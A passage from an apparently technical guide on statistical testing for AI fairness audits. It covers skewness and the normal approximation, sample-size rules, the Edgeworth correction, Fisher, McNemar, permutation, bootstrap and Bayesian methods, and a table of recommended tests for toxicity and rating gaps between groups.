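$$\frac{\gamma\,(2 \times 1.96^2+1) \times 0.0584}{6\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.085\,\gamma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

One tail gains this amount and the other loses it, so it cancels when they are added together. What remains shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the error in each tail shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The total false alarm rate can therefore be nearly right long before either tail is. For exponential data at $n=30$ the tail error is about 3.1 points, more than the 2.5% that the tail is supposed to contain, so the approximation is only a rough guide at that size. (Relative to the size of the tail, the error grows further out, which matters for very small significance levels.)

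### Is a sample of thirty enough?

Many textbooks say that the normal approximation is good enough from about 30 scores. In *An Investigation of the Large-Sample/Small-Sample Approach to the One-Sample Test*, Rhiel and Chaffin (1996) found that eight of the sixteen introductory textbooks they checked taught separate methods for large and small samples, usually replacing the t-distribution with the normal curve at 30. They tested this approach by drawing 40,000 samples of each size, from 10 to 200, from several distributions.

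A sample of 30 scores was enough for symmetric distributions with heavy tails but far too small for skewed ones. A nominal 2.5% tail counted as accurate if its true probability was between 2.0% and 3.0%. In right-skewed data the lower tail was too large. Among samples of up to 200 scores, it met this standard only at skewness 1.0, the mildest tested, and only with the t-distribution, at around 140 scores. It never met the standard at skewness 1.4 or 2.0.

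A sample well above 30 can still be too small for the normal approximation if the scores are very skewed, although Zhou and colleagues describe 30 as generally large enough. They are right that the assumption concerns the distribution of the mean, so skewed data don't rule out a t-test. They note that online samples are rarely small, and they suggest checking the distribution of the mean by resampling the data thousands of times.

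Under Cochran's rule, as stated in *Exploring a skewness conjecture* (Kott and Levine, 2024), a two-sided 95% interval is reasonable when the sample size is more than 25 times the square of the skewness. *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling* (Sugden, Smith and Jones, 2000) derives the rule mathematically and extends it to means with an estimated standard error. The rule also agrees with Hall's formula, in which skewness alone lowers coverage by $0.25\gamma^2/n$, or one percentage point at $n = 25\gamma^2$.

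Von Hippel states the rule without squaring the skewness, which must be a slip. At a skewness of 2, his version requires 50 scores and Cochran's requires 100. Hall's formula gives a coverage of 92.4% for 50 exponential scores, well short of the 94% von Hippel mentions, and 93.7% for 100.

Cochran's rule concerns only the total error. Boos and Hughes-Oliver (2000) simulated skewed distributions and found that the error in each tail was roughly proportional to the skewness divided by $\sqrt{n}$, as in Hall's analysis. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) turned this work into a rule for online experiments. When the skewness $\gamma$ is above 1 or below −1, each group should have at least $355\gamma^2$ users, which keeps the error in each tail between 2% and 3%. (Hall's leading term alone would give 286 instead of 355, so the rule is slightly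 cautious.) Revenue per user on Microsoft's search engine Bing had a skewness of about 18, so the rule required 114,000 users per group.

Hesterberg (2008), in *It's Time To Retire the "n >= 30" rule*, is stricter. He wants each tail to be within 10% of its nominal 2.5%, or between 2.25% and 2.75%, and reports that exponential data then need more than 5,000 scores. Hall's terms give about 4,900.

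| Rule for a single mean | Standard it is meant to meet | Scores needed at skewness 2 | Scores needed at skewness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 | None stated | 30 | 30 |
| 25 × skewness² | Two-sided coverage of about 94% | 100 | 400 |
| 355 × skewness² | Each tail between 2% and 3% | 1,420 | 5,680 |
| Within 10% in each tail | Each tail between 2.25% and 2.75% | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |

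The rules differ by a factor of more than a hundred mainly because they control different errors. Cochran's rule is enough for an auditor who will report only that a gap exists, but nearly every fairness audit also reports which group fares worse, and that requires the error rate to be accurate in each tail separately.

### Skewness in the difference between two groups

All four rules are for a single mean, but a fairness audit compares two. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the case of a difference between two means. It studies A/B tests, in which an online platform shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the averages, so the same mathematics applies to a group comparison.

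Call the smaller group X and the larger group Y. The variances of the two means add, but skewness depends on cubes, and a cube keeps its sign, so the skewness of one mean is subtracted from that of the other:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar{y}-\bar{x})^3\bigr] = \frac{\gamma_Y\sigma_Y^3}{n_Y^2} - \frac{\gamma_X\sigma_X^3}{n_X^2}$$

This holds when the expected scores are equal. Dividing the right-hand side by the cube of the standard error, $(\sigma_X^2/n_X+\sigma_Y^2/n_Y)^{3/2}$, gives the skewness of the difference, $\gamma_D$. Let $k = n_Y/n_X$ be the ratio of the group sizes and $N$ the total number of scores. If the groups have the same variance and the same skewness $\gamma$, the result is

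$$\gamma_D = \frac{\gamma\,(1-k)}{\sqrt{kN}}$$

When the groups are the same size, $k$ is 1 and the skewness cancels completely. When they are unequal, the smaller group's mean is more skewed because it averages fewer scores, and the skewness of the larger group's mean cancels only part of it.

### A lopsided test with the right total

Gong and colleagues prove that the two tails err in opposite directions. At the 0.05 level, the approximate probabilities of a false alarm are

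$$P(\text{larger group falsely higher}) \approx 0.025 - 0.085\,\gamma_D$$

$$P(\text{larger group falsely lower}) \approx 0.025 + 0.085\,\gamma_D$$

When scores are right-skewed and the groups differ in size, $\gamma_D$ is negative. The test then produces false positives in favor of the larger group more than 2.5% of the time, and in favor of the smaller group less than 2.5% of the time.

Suppose an auditor compares toxicity scores with a skewness of 4, and the majority group has nine times as many outputs as the minority group. The skewness of the difference is

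$$\gamma_D = \frac{4 \times (1-9)}{\sqrt{9N}} = -\frac{10.67}{\sqrt{N}}$$

so the error in each tail is about $0.90/\sqrt{N}$. Keeping it within 0.01 requires $\sqrt{N}$ to be at least 90, or about 8,100 outputs in total, of which 810 are from the minority group.

Even then, the minority group's scores would be significantly lower in about 3.5% of audits of a fair model and significantly higher in 1.5%. Because the total is the intended 5%, an auditor who checked the test on simulated data with no real gap would miss this imbalance unless they counted rejections separately for each direction.

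The required sample size depends heavily on how the sample is split between the two groups. The next table gives the sizes that keep the probability in each tail within 0.01 of 0.025 when both groups have a skewness of 4 and the same variance.

| Split between the groups | Total outputs | Outputs in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | No minimum from skewness | No minimum from skewness |
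| 80 / 20 | 2,600 | 520 |
| 90 / 10 | 8,100 | 810 |
| 95 / 5 | 19,500 | 980 |
| 99 / 1 | 111,000 | 1,110 |

As the split becomes more extreme, the smaller group's required size levels off at about 1,150. The larger group's mean is then practically exact, so the comparison becomes a test of a single mean. These figures use only the leading term and are least reliable for small samples. The proof also excludes scores that take only a few fixed values, such as whole-number ratings, which have an additional rounding error like the one in de Moivre's coin tosses.

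### Which group the false alarms favor

When toxicity scores are right-skewed, a false positive usually makes the smaller group's replies look less toxic. Helpfulness ratings that cluster near the top of the scale are left-skewed, so a false positive usually makes the smaller group's replies look more helpful. In both cases the model seems to treat the smaller group better, because a small sample often contains too few of the rare bad replies. This makes the group's mean look too favorable and the estimated standard error too small. If the rare outcomes are good ones, such as very warm replies, the smaller group tends to look worse off.

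The thin tail on the other side makes the test stricter than the auditor intended in the direction that matters most. A fair model would produce a significantly higher mean toxicity score for the minority group only 1.5% of the time, instead of 2.5%, so the test is more likely to miss a model that really does give that group more toxic replies.

The loss of power depends on the size of the harm. Rhiel and Chaffin measured it for a single mean, using exponential data, a one-sided level of 0.005 and a true excess of half a standard deviation. With ten scores, the t-test detected the excess 3% of the time, compared with 10% for normal data. With 30 scores, the rates were 51% and 50%, and with 40, the test detected the excess more often in the skewed data. So the loss mostly affects excesses that the audit would probably have missed anyway, but it still matters when there are few outputs from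 the minority group.

### Simulations with skewed data

Gong and colleagues checked their theory on simulated scores from a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal and whose skewness is 6.2. Both groups had the same distribution, and the larger one had five times as many scores. They ran 10,000 tests at each sample size. Adding the tail errors they report to 2.5% gives these false alarm rates for the t-test:

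| Total scores | Scores in the smaller group | Smaller group falsely lower | Smaller group falsely higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 250 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| 5,988 | 998 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 23,952 | 3,992 | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

With about 6,000 scores, the total false-positive rate is almost exactly right, but false positives are twice as common in one direction as in the other. Simulation noise is around 0.2 percentage points per tail.

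The leading error term gives a requirement of 8,712 scores to keep the error in each tail within 0.01. Gong and colleagues also give a refined formula that includes kurtosis, which lowers the requirement to 5,986, but it appears to contain a sign error. The formula adds a correction of the same sign to both tails, and since the main errors have opposite signs, the correction always makes one tail worse. The requirement should therefore go up, and changing the sign raises it to about 11,000. The simulations can't show which figure is right, because the larger tail error was 0.009 at 5,988 scores and 0.011 at 9,504, a difference well within the noise. An auditor would do better to use the leading term and allow some margin.

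The first of two measures from a large online platform was the number of videos each user published. Between 5% and 10% of users had published 60% to 70% of the videos, and the skewness was 14.9, far above the 2 or 3 that von Hippel describes as the usual practical limit. With groups in a ratio of five to one, the leading term gives a required sample of about 51,000 users. With 9,000 users, the t-test's tail probabilities were 5.0% and 1.2%. The second measure, time spent live streaming, had a skewness of 5.1 and groups in a ratio of ten to one. Its required sample is about 15,000 users, and with 2,200 the tail probabilities were 5.4% and 1.0%.

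Some of the platform's other measures would need hundreds of millions of users for the normal approximation to hold. Model scores are unlikely to be that extreme because most have a fixed maximum, but a toxicity score that is near zero for all but one reply in 250 has a skewness of about 16.

### Correcting the p-value

If the auditor can't collect enough scores, a correction can take the skewness into account. It uses an Edgeworth expansion, which adds terms for skewness and kurtosis to the normal curve. Hall's formula comes from the same kind of expansion. Gong and colleagues apply it in three steps:

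1. Estimate the variance, skewness and kurtosis of each group from its scores, and calculate $\gamma_D$.
2. Replace the normal area $\Phi(z)$ with
$$G(z) = \Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\left[\frac{\gamma_D}{6}(2z^2+1) + q(z)\right]$$
where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve and $q(z)$ is a smaller term that depends on the kurtosis and the squared skewness. If the result is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
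3. Take the smaller of $G(Z)$ and $1-G(Z)$ and double it.

In the toxicity audit with 8,100 outputs, $\gamma_D$ is −0.119. If Z is 2.0 in absolute value, the ordinary p-value is 0.046 whichever group scored higher. With the skewness term alone, the corrected p-value is 0.065 if the minority group scored lower and 0.026 if it scored higher. After the correction, the evidence is therefore stronger when the difference is a harm to the minority group.

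The correction worked well in the lognormal simulations once the sample was moderately large. At 5,988 scores, both tails were 2.6%. At 1,500, they were 3.9% and 2.5%, compared with 5.0% and 1.2% for the t-test. In Gong and colleagues' video data, one tail was still 4.1% at 9,000 users and 3.8% at 12,000, despite their statement that the corrected test stays within 0.01 per tail even for much smaller samples than the t-test needs.

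This is probably because the correction estimates skewness from the same scores. A sample that misses the rare high scores has a low mean, a low standard error and a low estimated skewness, so the correction is too small in the samples that cause most of the false alarms. Skewness estimates from earlier audits with the same scoring tool would help, and Gong and colleagues make a similar suggestion for calculating the minimum sample size.

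### Why equal groups escape the 355 rule

For toxicity scores with a skewness of 4, the $355\gamma^2$ rule gives a minimum of 5,680 outputs per group. The auditor can ignore this minimum if the two groups are the same size and their scores have the same distribution. The distribution of Z is then symmetric around zero at any sample size, because swapping the groups changes only the sign of Z. Kohavi and colleagues recommend equal groups for this reason. With equal groups, the required sample size usually depends on the size of the gap the auditor needs to detect.

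This exemption doesn't cover every case where the null hypothesis is true, because the null hypothesis requires only that the expected scores are equal. A model that meets this condition could give one group steady, mildly toxic replies and the other group mostly harmless replies with a few terrible ones, and then the skewness doesn't cancel. If one group has a skewness of 4 and the other is symmetric with the same variance, keeping each tail probability within 0.01 of its nominal value takes roughly 150 outputs per group. If the symmetric group's scores hardly vary, it takes about 1,150 per group, the same as for a single mean. Both figures are far below what an auditor would need with groups in a ratio of 99 to 1.

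Parallel prompts automatically produce equal groups. If a fair model's replies to the two versions of a prompt have the same distribution, the difference within a pair is as likely to be +0.3 as −0.3, so the differences in a paired test aren't skewed either. The word counts of Liu and colleagues were extremely skewed because most replies contained no family words, but with 300,000 replies in each group, the effect of that skew on the normal approximation is negligible.

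Auditors who collect real conversations usually have unequal groups. They could randomly discard outputs from the larger group until the sizes match, but that wastes data. With 7,290 outputs in one group and 810 in the other, cutting the larger group to 810 would raise the standard error by 34%. Collecting more outputs from the smaller group is better because it reduces both the standard error and the lopsidedness.

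Another option is to reduce the skewness. Kohavi and colleagues capped Bing's revenue at $10 per user per week, which lowered the skewness from about 18 to about 5 and cut the required sample from 114,000 users to under 10,000. Von Hippel describes transformations such as the logarithm, which pull in a long right tail, but warns that conclusions about the transformed scores may not apply to the original ones. This is a serious drawback in a fairness audit, because two groups can have the same average log toxicity but different average toxicity. A cap on toxicity scores also removes some of the difference between an unpleasant reply and an appalling one. An auditor who caps or transforms the scores is testing a different definition of fairness, and should choose it before seeing the results.

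With clustered scores, the sample size in all these formulas is the number of independent units, so an audit of 20 names per group has a sample size of 20 per group. Averaging each name's scores reduces skewness from individual replies, but not from differences between names. If the model's replies are unusually toxic for one name in twenty, the averages can be as skewed as the toxicity scores in the example, and adding prompts per name won't fix this.

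## Small samples, rare outcomes and the tests that replace Z

An auditor sends a chatbot 200 prompts from each of two groups. Five of the replies to group B are toxic, and none of the replies to group A are. At the 0.05 level, the model fails under the Z-test, which gives a p-value of 0.024, but passes under Fisher's exact test, which counts possible outcomes instead of using the normal curve and gives 0.061.

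Fisher's method takes the five toxic replies as given and works out how a fair model would distribute them. Each one is about equally likely to land in either group, so the chance that all five land together is about 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, as with five coin tosses that all come out the same. (The exact figure is 6.1%, because each toxic reply uses up one of the 200 places in its group.)

### Why rare outcomes break the approximation

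Counts change in whole steps, and when events are few, each step changes the p-value a lot. With five toxic replies in total, Fisher's p-value is 0.061 if all five come from one group and 0.37 if they split four to one. No p-value between those two is possible, so a smooth curve can't fit well. In *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, 10,000 simulated comparisons of two groups of ten with yes-or-no outcomes produced only a few different p-values.

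The standard error is also a problem. All of group A's scores are 0, so its sample variance is 0, and the formula treats its toxicity rate as exactly zero. But a model with a true rate of 1% would give 200 harmless replies in a row about 13% of the time. The same thing happens when every score is 1, for example if all of a group's replies are helpful.

When the groups are the same size, these two faults matter less than the gap between 0.024 and 0.061 suggests. If both groups had a true toxicity rate of 1.25%, the Z-test would reject in about 4.5% of audits of this size, close to the intended 5%, while Fisher's test would reject in only 0.8%. So Fisher's p-value isn't necessarily the right one.

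The problem is much worse when the groups are unequal in size. If group A again has no toxic replies in 200 but the other group has 18 in 1,800, the standard error comes entirely from the larger group and is tiny. Z is therefore 4.3, although Fisher's p-value is 0.25. A fair model with a 1% toxicity rate would fail this Z-test in at least 13% of audits, nearly always because the smaller group had no toxic replies and so seemed to be treated better.

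| Method | 0 of 200 against 5 of 200 | 0 of 200 against 18 of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpooled Z-test | p = 0.024 | p = 0.00002 |
| Pooled Z-test | p = 0.024 | p = 0.16 |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.061 | p = 0.25 |
| Fisher's test with the mid-p correction | p = 0.030 | p = 0.15 |
| 95% interval for the gap, ordinary formula (points) | 0.3 to 4.7 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 95% interval for the gap, Newcombe's method (points) | 0.1 to 5.7 | −0.9 to 1.6 |
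| Bayesian probability that group A's rate is lower | 98.5% | 87% |

In the equal audit, most of the replacements reject along with Z, though less comfortably. In the unequal audit, none of them does.

### Simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval for one model's accuracy did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for the difference between two models also fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples.

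The 92.5% averages easy and hard cases. With 100 items and a true rate of 50%, the ordinary interval contains the true rate 94.3% of the time. At a true rate of 2%, which is closer to the usual situation in toxicity audits, coverage is about 87%, mainly because 13% of samples contain no events and give an interval of zero width.

Clustered standard errors didn't solve the problem either. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of questions grouped by task, neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula reached the right coverage in small samples. A clustered formula estimates variance from the clusters, so an audit with only a handful of names as clusters provides little data for that estimate.

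When two models answered the same questions and had the same true accuracy, the ordinary paired intervals covered the true difference about as well as Bayesian ones. The ordinary intervals did noticeably worse when the accuracies were far apart. For fairness audits, a test of "no gap" is therefore safer than an interval around a large gap.

In their paper's title, Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but they refuse to name a minimum. They argue that whether a sample is large enough depends heavily on the context and is hard to know beforehand. One objection is that the approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. They accept this for benchmarks with thousands of items, but reply that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse in large samples and much better in small ones.

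The number of events is a better guide than the number of replies to whether a sample is large enough for the Z-test. Ten thousand replies with three toxic ones are a small sample for a toxicity test, while 100 replies, half of them positive, are enough for a rough test of positive sentiment.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's test comes close to the intended false alarm rate for most numeric scores. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated two groups with equal means, skewness from 1 to 4 and standard deviations that differed by 5% to 50%. Averaged over these cases, Welch's test rejected the hypothesis of equal means about 4% of the time with ten scores per group and 5% with 100 or more.

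His groups were always the same size and equally skewed, so most of the skewness cancelled. With unequal groups, Welch's test has the same lopsided tails as Z.

The t-test also doesn't correct a sample variance of zero. In the equal toxicity audit, it gives a p-value of 0.025 instead of 0.024, because the t-distribution's fatter tails allow for ordinary error in a variance estimate but not for a group whose rare events haven't appeared yet. Bowyer and colleagues found that t-based intervals for yes-or-no scores had better coverage than normal ones but could be more than 100 percentage points wide, and therefore useless, in the smallest samples.

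### Fisher's exact test and the mid-p correction

Fisher's test takes the four counts in a two-by-two table. If the replies are independent and the groups have the same true rate, its false alarm rate never exceeds the significance level, whatever the sample size. But the test is conservative. With equal groups of 200, it can't reject at the 0.05 level unless there are at least six events in total, and if there are exactly six, they must all fall in one group (p = 0.030).

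Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, show how much the choice of method can matter. For one success in ten against five in ten, the pooled Z-test gives a p-value of 0.051 and Fisher's test gives 0.141. Other standard methods range from 0.049 to 0.143. (The unpooled Z-test, which they don't list, gives 0.030.)

Statisticians disagree about why Fisher's test is conservative. The test fixes the total number of events, although an auditor doesn't know in advance how many toxic replies there will be. *Unconditional* exact tests fix only the group sizes. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* describes them as less conservative and more powerful, and reports that fixing the total loses up to 26% of the information. Choi and colleagues think this loss is often negligible and attribute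 the conservatism to the discreteness of the counts.

The mid-p correction is a simple remedy that counts the observed table at half its probability and more extreme tables in full. In the equal toxicity audit, the observed table has a probability of 0.0305, so one tail is 0.0152 and the two-sided p-value is 0.030. The correction gives up Fisher's guarantee, so its false alarm rate can go slightly above 0.05, but that seems a good trade for most audits.

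With parallel prompts, McNemar's test replaces Fisher's. It ignores the pairs in which both replies got the same score and counts the rest. If $b$ pairs were toxic only for group A and $c$ only for group B, then

$$Z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* gives an example in which 2 of 21 children had overly reactive airways before a stem cell transplant and 8 of the 21 did afterwards. The published p-values imply that eight children's results changed, seven in one direction and one in the other. Z is therefore 6/√8 = 2.12, with a p-value of 0.034. The exact conditional test gives 0.070, and its mid-p version gives 0.039. The paper recommends against ever reporting the exact conditional test, because it is very conservative and has poor power.

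### Wilson and Newcombe intervals

The ordinary interval uses the variance at the observed rate, which is zero when there are no events. Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval uses the variance at each candidate true rate $p$. It keeps every $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors, and its two ends solve

$$(\hat p - p)^2 = 1.96^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

For 0 toxic replies in 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.84/203.84 = 1.9%, so a true rate of 1.5% is still plausible. For 5 in 200, it runs from 1.1% to 5.7%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson's interval had close to the right coverage even in small samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be.

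Newcombe's 1998 method combines two Wilson intervals into one for the gap. Write $l$ and $u$ for the lower and upper ends of each group's interval. The lower end for the gap $\hat p_B-\hat p_A$ is

$$(\hat p_B-\hat p_A)-\sqrt{(\hat p_B-l_B)^2+(u_A-\hat p_A)^2}$$

and the upper end swaps the roles of $l$ and $u$ and adds the square root. In the equal toxicity audit, the lower end is 2.5 − √(1.43² + 1.88²) = 0.1 points. The term of 1.88 is group A's uncertainty, which the ordinary formula leaves out completely.

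Newcombe's method works only for rates computed from independent replies, and its intervals are not guaranteed to reach their nominal coverage. An auditor with parallel prompts or clustered replies needs a different method.

### Permutation tests

Permutation tests shuffle the group labels and work for any kind of score. If a fair model's scores have exactly the same distribution in both groups, the labels are arbitrary, so the test has the correct false alarm rate at any sample size, however skewed the scores are.

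But one group's scores may vary more even when the expected scores are equal, and then it matters which statistic the auditor shuffles.

The obvious choice is the raw difference in means. After shuffling, both groups draw from the same pool, and the variance of the shuffled gap is approximately

$$\frac{n_A\sigma_A^2+n_B\sigma_B^2}{n_A+n_B}\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right)=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}$$

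The true variance is $\sigma_A^2/n_A+\sigma_B^2/n_B$, but shuffling in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, state that in large samples, permuting the raw difference is therefore valid only if the two groups have equal sizes or equal variances.

Suppose group A has 100 scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 and group B has 900 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true standard error of the gap between the group means is 0.030, but the gaps from shuffling group labels have a standard deviation of only 0.014. A model with equal expected scores for both groups would therefore fail the test 36% of the time. If the standard deviations were swapped, such a model would practically never fail, and the test would miss many real gaps.

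The remedy is to recalculate Z for every shuffle, using the shuffled groups' own variances. Chung and Romano show that this version is exact when the distributions are identical and has the right false alarm rate in large samples when only the means are equal. In simulations in *Randomization Inference* (2024), permuting the raw difference rejected too often, while permuting the Z-statistic rejected at about the right rate. *Fast Approximation of Small p-values in Permutation Tests by Partitioning the Permutations* (2016) found that permuting the raw difference was inaccurate when groups of 20 to 60 were compared with groups of 100, but the problem nearly disappeared when the groups were the same size.

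Groups of equal size can still give unequal samples for comparing miss rates, because only the actual positives count. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated a classifier that missed 10% of actual positives in both groups, with 200 people per group. Actual positives made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the test compared about 160 people with 40. Over 10,000 simulations at the 0.05 level, the permutation test had a false alarm rate of 12.2% when it used the raw difference in miss rates and 4.9% when it used the Z-statistic.

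The variance argument gives almost the same error rate. Shuffling evens out the true positives to about 100 per group, which multiplies the standard error by 0.8. The effective cutoff falls from 1.96 to 1.96 × 0.8 = 1.57, for a false alarm rate of 11.7%. DiCiccio and colleagues also tested FairTest, an open-source auditing package that runs a permutation test on the raw correlation. In their example, the model's errors were uncorrelated with the protected attribute but varied more for some values of it, and FairTest rejected the true hypothesis of no correlation 75% of the time.

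For yes-or-no scores, shuffling the group labels gives the same result as Fisher's exact test, so it is just as conservative. In the toxicity audit with unequal group sizes, the permuted Z-statistic gives a p-value of 0.15 because 15% of shuffles leave the smaller group with no toxic replies.

Permutation tests also need enough units to shuffle. With three names per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four per group, it is 0.029. When scores are skewed, the auditor should calculate a p-value for each tail and double the smaller one to keep false alarms at 2.5% in each direction.

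### The bootstrap

The bootstrap repeatedly resamples each group's scores with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting differences between groups to measure uncertainty. It doesn't require a formula for the standard error, so it can be used for medians, ratios and other statistics whose standard errors are hard to derive.

The bootstrap can only resample replies the auditor has already collected. If all 200 of group A's replies are harmless, every resample will contain only harmless replies, and the bootstrap will have the same error as the Z formula. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples, even with 10,000 resamples per interval. In the classifier simulation, a basic bootstrap had a false alarm rate of 10.8%.

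The bootstrap is more useful as part of a permutation test. When a fairness measure has no standard error formula, DiCiccio and colleagues estimate the standard error with the bootstrap, divide the gap between groups by that estimate, and get the p-value from the permutation test.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible true rates before seeing the data, and updates it with the counts to get a posterior. With a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior for a group with $k$ toxic replies out of $n$ is a Beta($1+k$, $1+n-k$) distribution. This has the same effect as adding one toxic and one harmless reply to the data. The auditor draws thousands of rates for each group from its posterior, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval for the difference in rates.

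A group with no toxic replies still has a spread of plausible rates, so the variance is never zero. The result is also easier to explain than a p-value, which doesn't give the probability that one group's true rate is lower than the other's. In the equal toxicity audit, the probability that group A's true rate is lower than group B's is 98.5%, given the flat prior.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples and found excellent coverage. Their test somewhat favored the method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution they used as the prior. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide in small samples, though they generally covered the true value at least as often as the ordinary intervals did.

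### A test that switches methods by size

Ferrara and colleagues combine the two approaches in a procedure called SAFT (Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing), which compares the rate of favourable decisions in a subgroup with the rate among everyone else. SAFT uses the normal approximation if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the subgroup. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval with a flat prior and rejects the hypothesis of equal rates if the interval excludes zero. A subgroup of 10,000 with only 12 favourable decisions therefore gets the Bayesian test.

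They tried it on a model that predicts high incomes from US census data. These are 95% intervals for the gap, in percentage points, for four subgroups:

| People in the subgroup | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
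| 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With two people, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both put the gap within a range of about one point, which is implausibly narrow for so small a sample. By 210 people, the three methods nearly agree.

The exact switching point seems to matter little. Across all subgroups and 20 random splits of the data, SAFT flagged 1,159 violations when it switched at a count of 1, compared with 1,098 at 10 and 1,097 at 30. Nobody knows how many of those subgroups the model really treats unfairly, so the similar totals don't prove that either test is accurate.

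The flat prior can also mislead when the outcome is rare. Suppose a chatbot's toxicity rate is 0.1% in a very large group, and a small group has 20 replies, none of them toxic. The flat prior gives a 98% probability that the small group's rate is higher than 0.1%, because it treats all rates as equally likely and nearly all of them are higher. Under SAFT's rule, the auditor would conclude that the model is significantly more toxic to a group that has had no toxic replies. Ferrara and colleagues allow other priors, and an auditor of rare harms should use one based on earlier data and check how much the result depends on that choice.

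### The Mann–Whitney test answers a different question

Many auditors with skewed scores turn to the Mann–Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test), which replaces scores with ranks. However, its null hypothesis isn't that the expected scores are equal. It is that a random score from one group is as likely to be above as below a random score from the other:

$$P(X<Y)+\tfrac12 P(X=Y)=\tfrac12$$

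Suppose every reply to group A has a toxicity score of 0.05, while 95% of the replies to group B score 0.02 and 5% score 0.62. Both means are 0.05, so the model is fair if fairness means equal expected scores. But group A's reply is more toxic in 95% of comparisons, so the Mann–Whitney test will reject even with a modest sample.

Even a small difference in spread can make the Mann–Whitney test reject when two groups have the same mean and median. In one of Fagerland's simulations, the groups had equal means, equal medians and a skewness of 3, but their standard deviations differed by 10%. With 1,000 scores per group, the Mann–Whitney test rejected 99% of the time and Welch's test 5.1%. The Mann–Whitney test becomes more sensitive to such differences as the sample grows, so it is least suitable as a substitute for Z in large audits, where Welch's test works well.

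The large audit by Elbouanani and colleagues uses rank tests for its p-values but describes gaps in mean bias scores, such as the gap favoring female politicians. The rank test's p-value supports the claim that women tend to rank higher than men, which is related to a gap in means but not the same as one.

Some statisticians prefer to compare ranks rather than means. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* argues that means are not meaningful for ordinal data such as Likert scales, where the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. This is a good reason to choose a different definition of fairness before the audit, but not to switch tests after seeing skewed scores.

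### Which test to use

The table below gives default tests for equal expected scores, based on these results. The boundary of 30 comes from SAFT, and the others are rules of thumb. "Smallest count" means the smallest of the four counts in a yes-or-no comparison, and "events" means cases of the rarer outcome. For clustered scores, the auditor averages within each cluster, uses the number of clusters as the group size and follows the rows for numeric scores. The auditor should fix these rules in advance, because the number of events isn't known until the scores are in.

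| Type of score | Smaller group | Events | Test | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Any size | Smallest count 30 or more | Z-test | Ordinary |
| Yes or no | Any size | Smallest count under 30 | Mid-p, or Fisher's exact test if a false alarm would be costly | Newcombe |
| Yes or no | Same size as the other group | Fewer than 5 in total | None; collect more replies | Newcombe |
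| Yes or no, parallel prompts | Any size | Any number of pairs that differ | McNemar's test with mid-p | Paired Bayesian |
| Numeric | Several hundred or more | Not applicable | Z-test or Welch's t-test, after checking skewness if the groups are unequal | Ordinary |
| Numeric | 10 to a few hundred | Not applicable | Welch's t-test, or a permutation test on Z if scores are very skewed | Welch |
| Numeric | 4 to 9 | Not applicable | Permutation test on Z | Welch, as a rough guide |
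| Numeric | 3 or fewer in both groups | Not applicable | None; report the scores themselves | None |

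## Choosing cut-offs, tolerances and significance levels

Every test so far ends in a p-value, but whether a model passes also depends on three numbers that the auditor chooses: the significance level for the p-value, the tolerance for the size of the gap, and the cut-off, which is the score above which an output counts as positive, toxic or selected. People often call all three "the threshold", which makes it easy to justify one with reasons that apply only to another.

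### The same scores at five cut-offs

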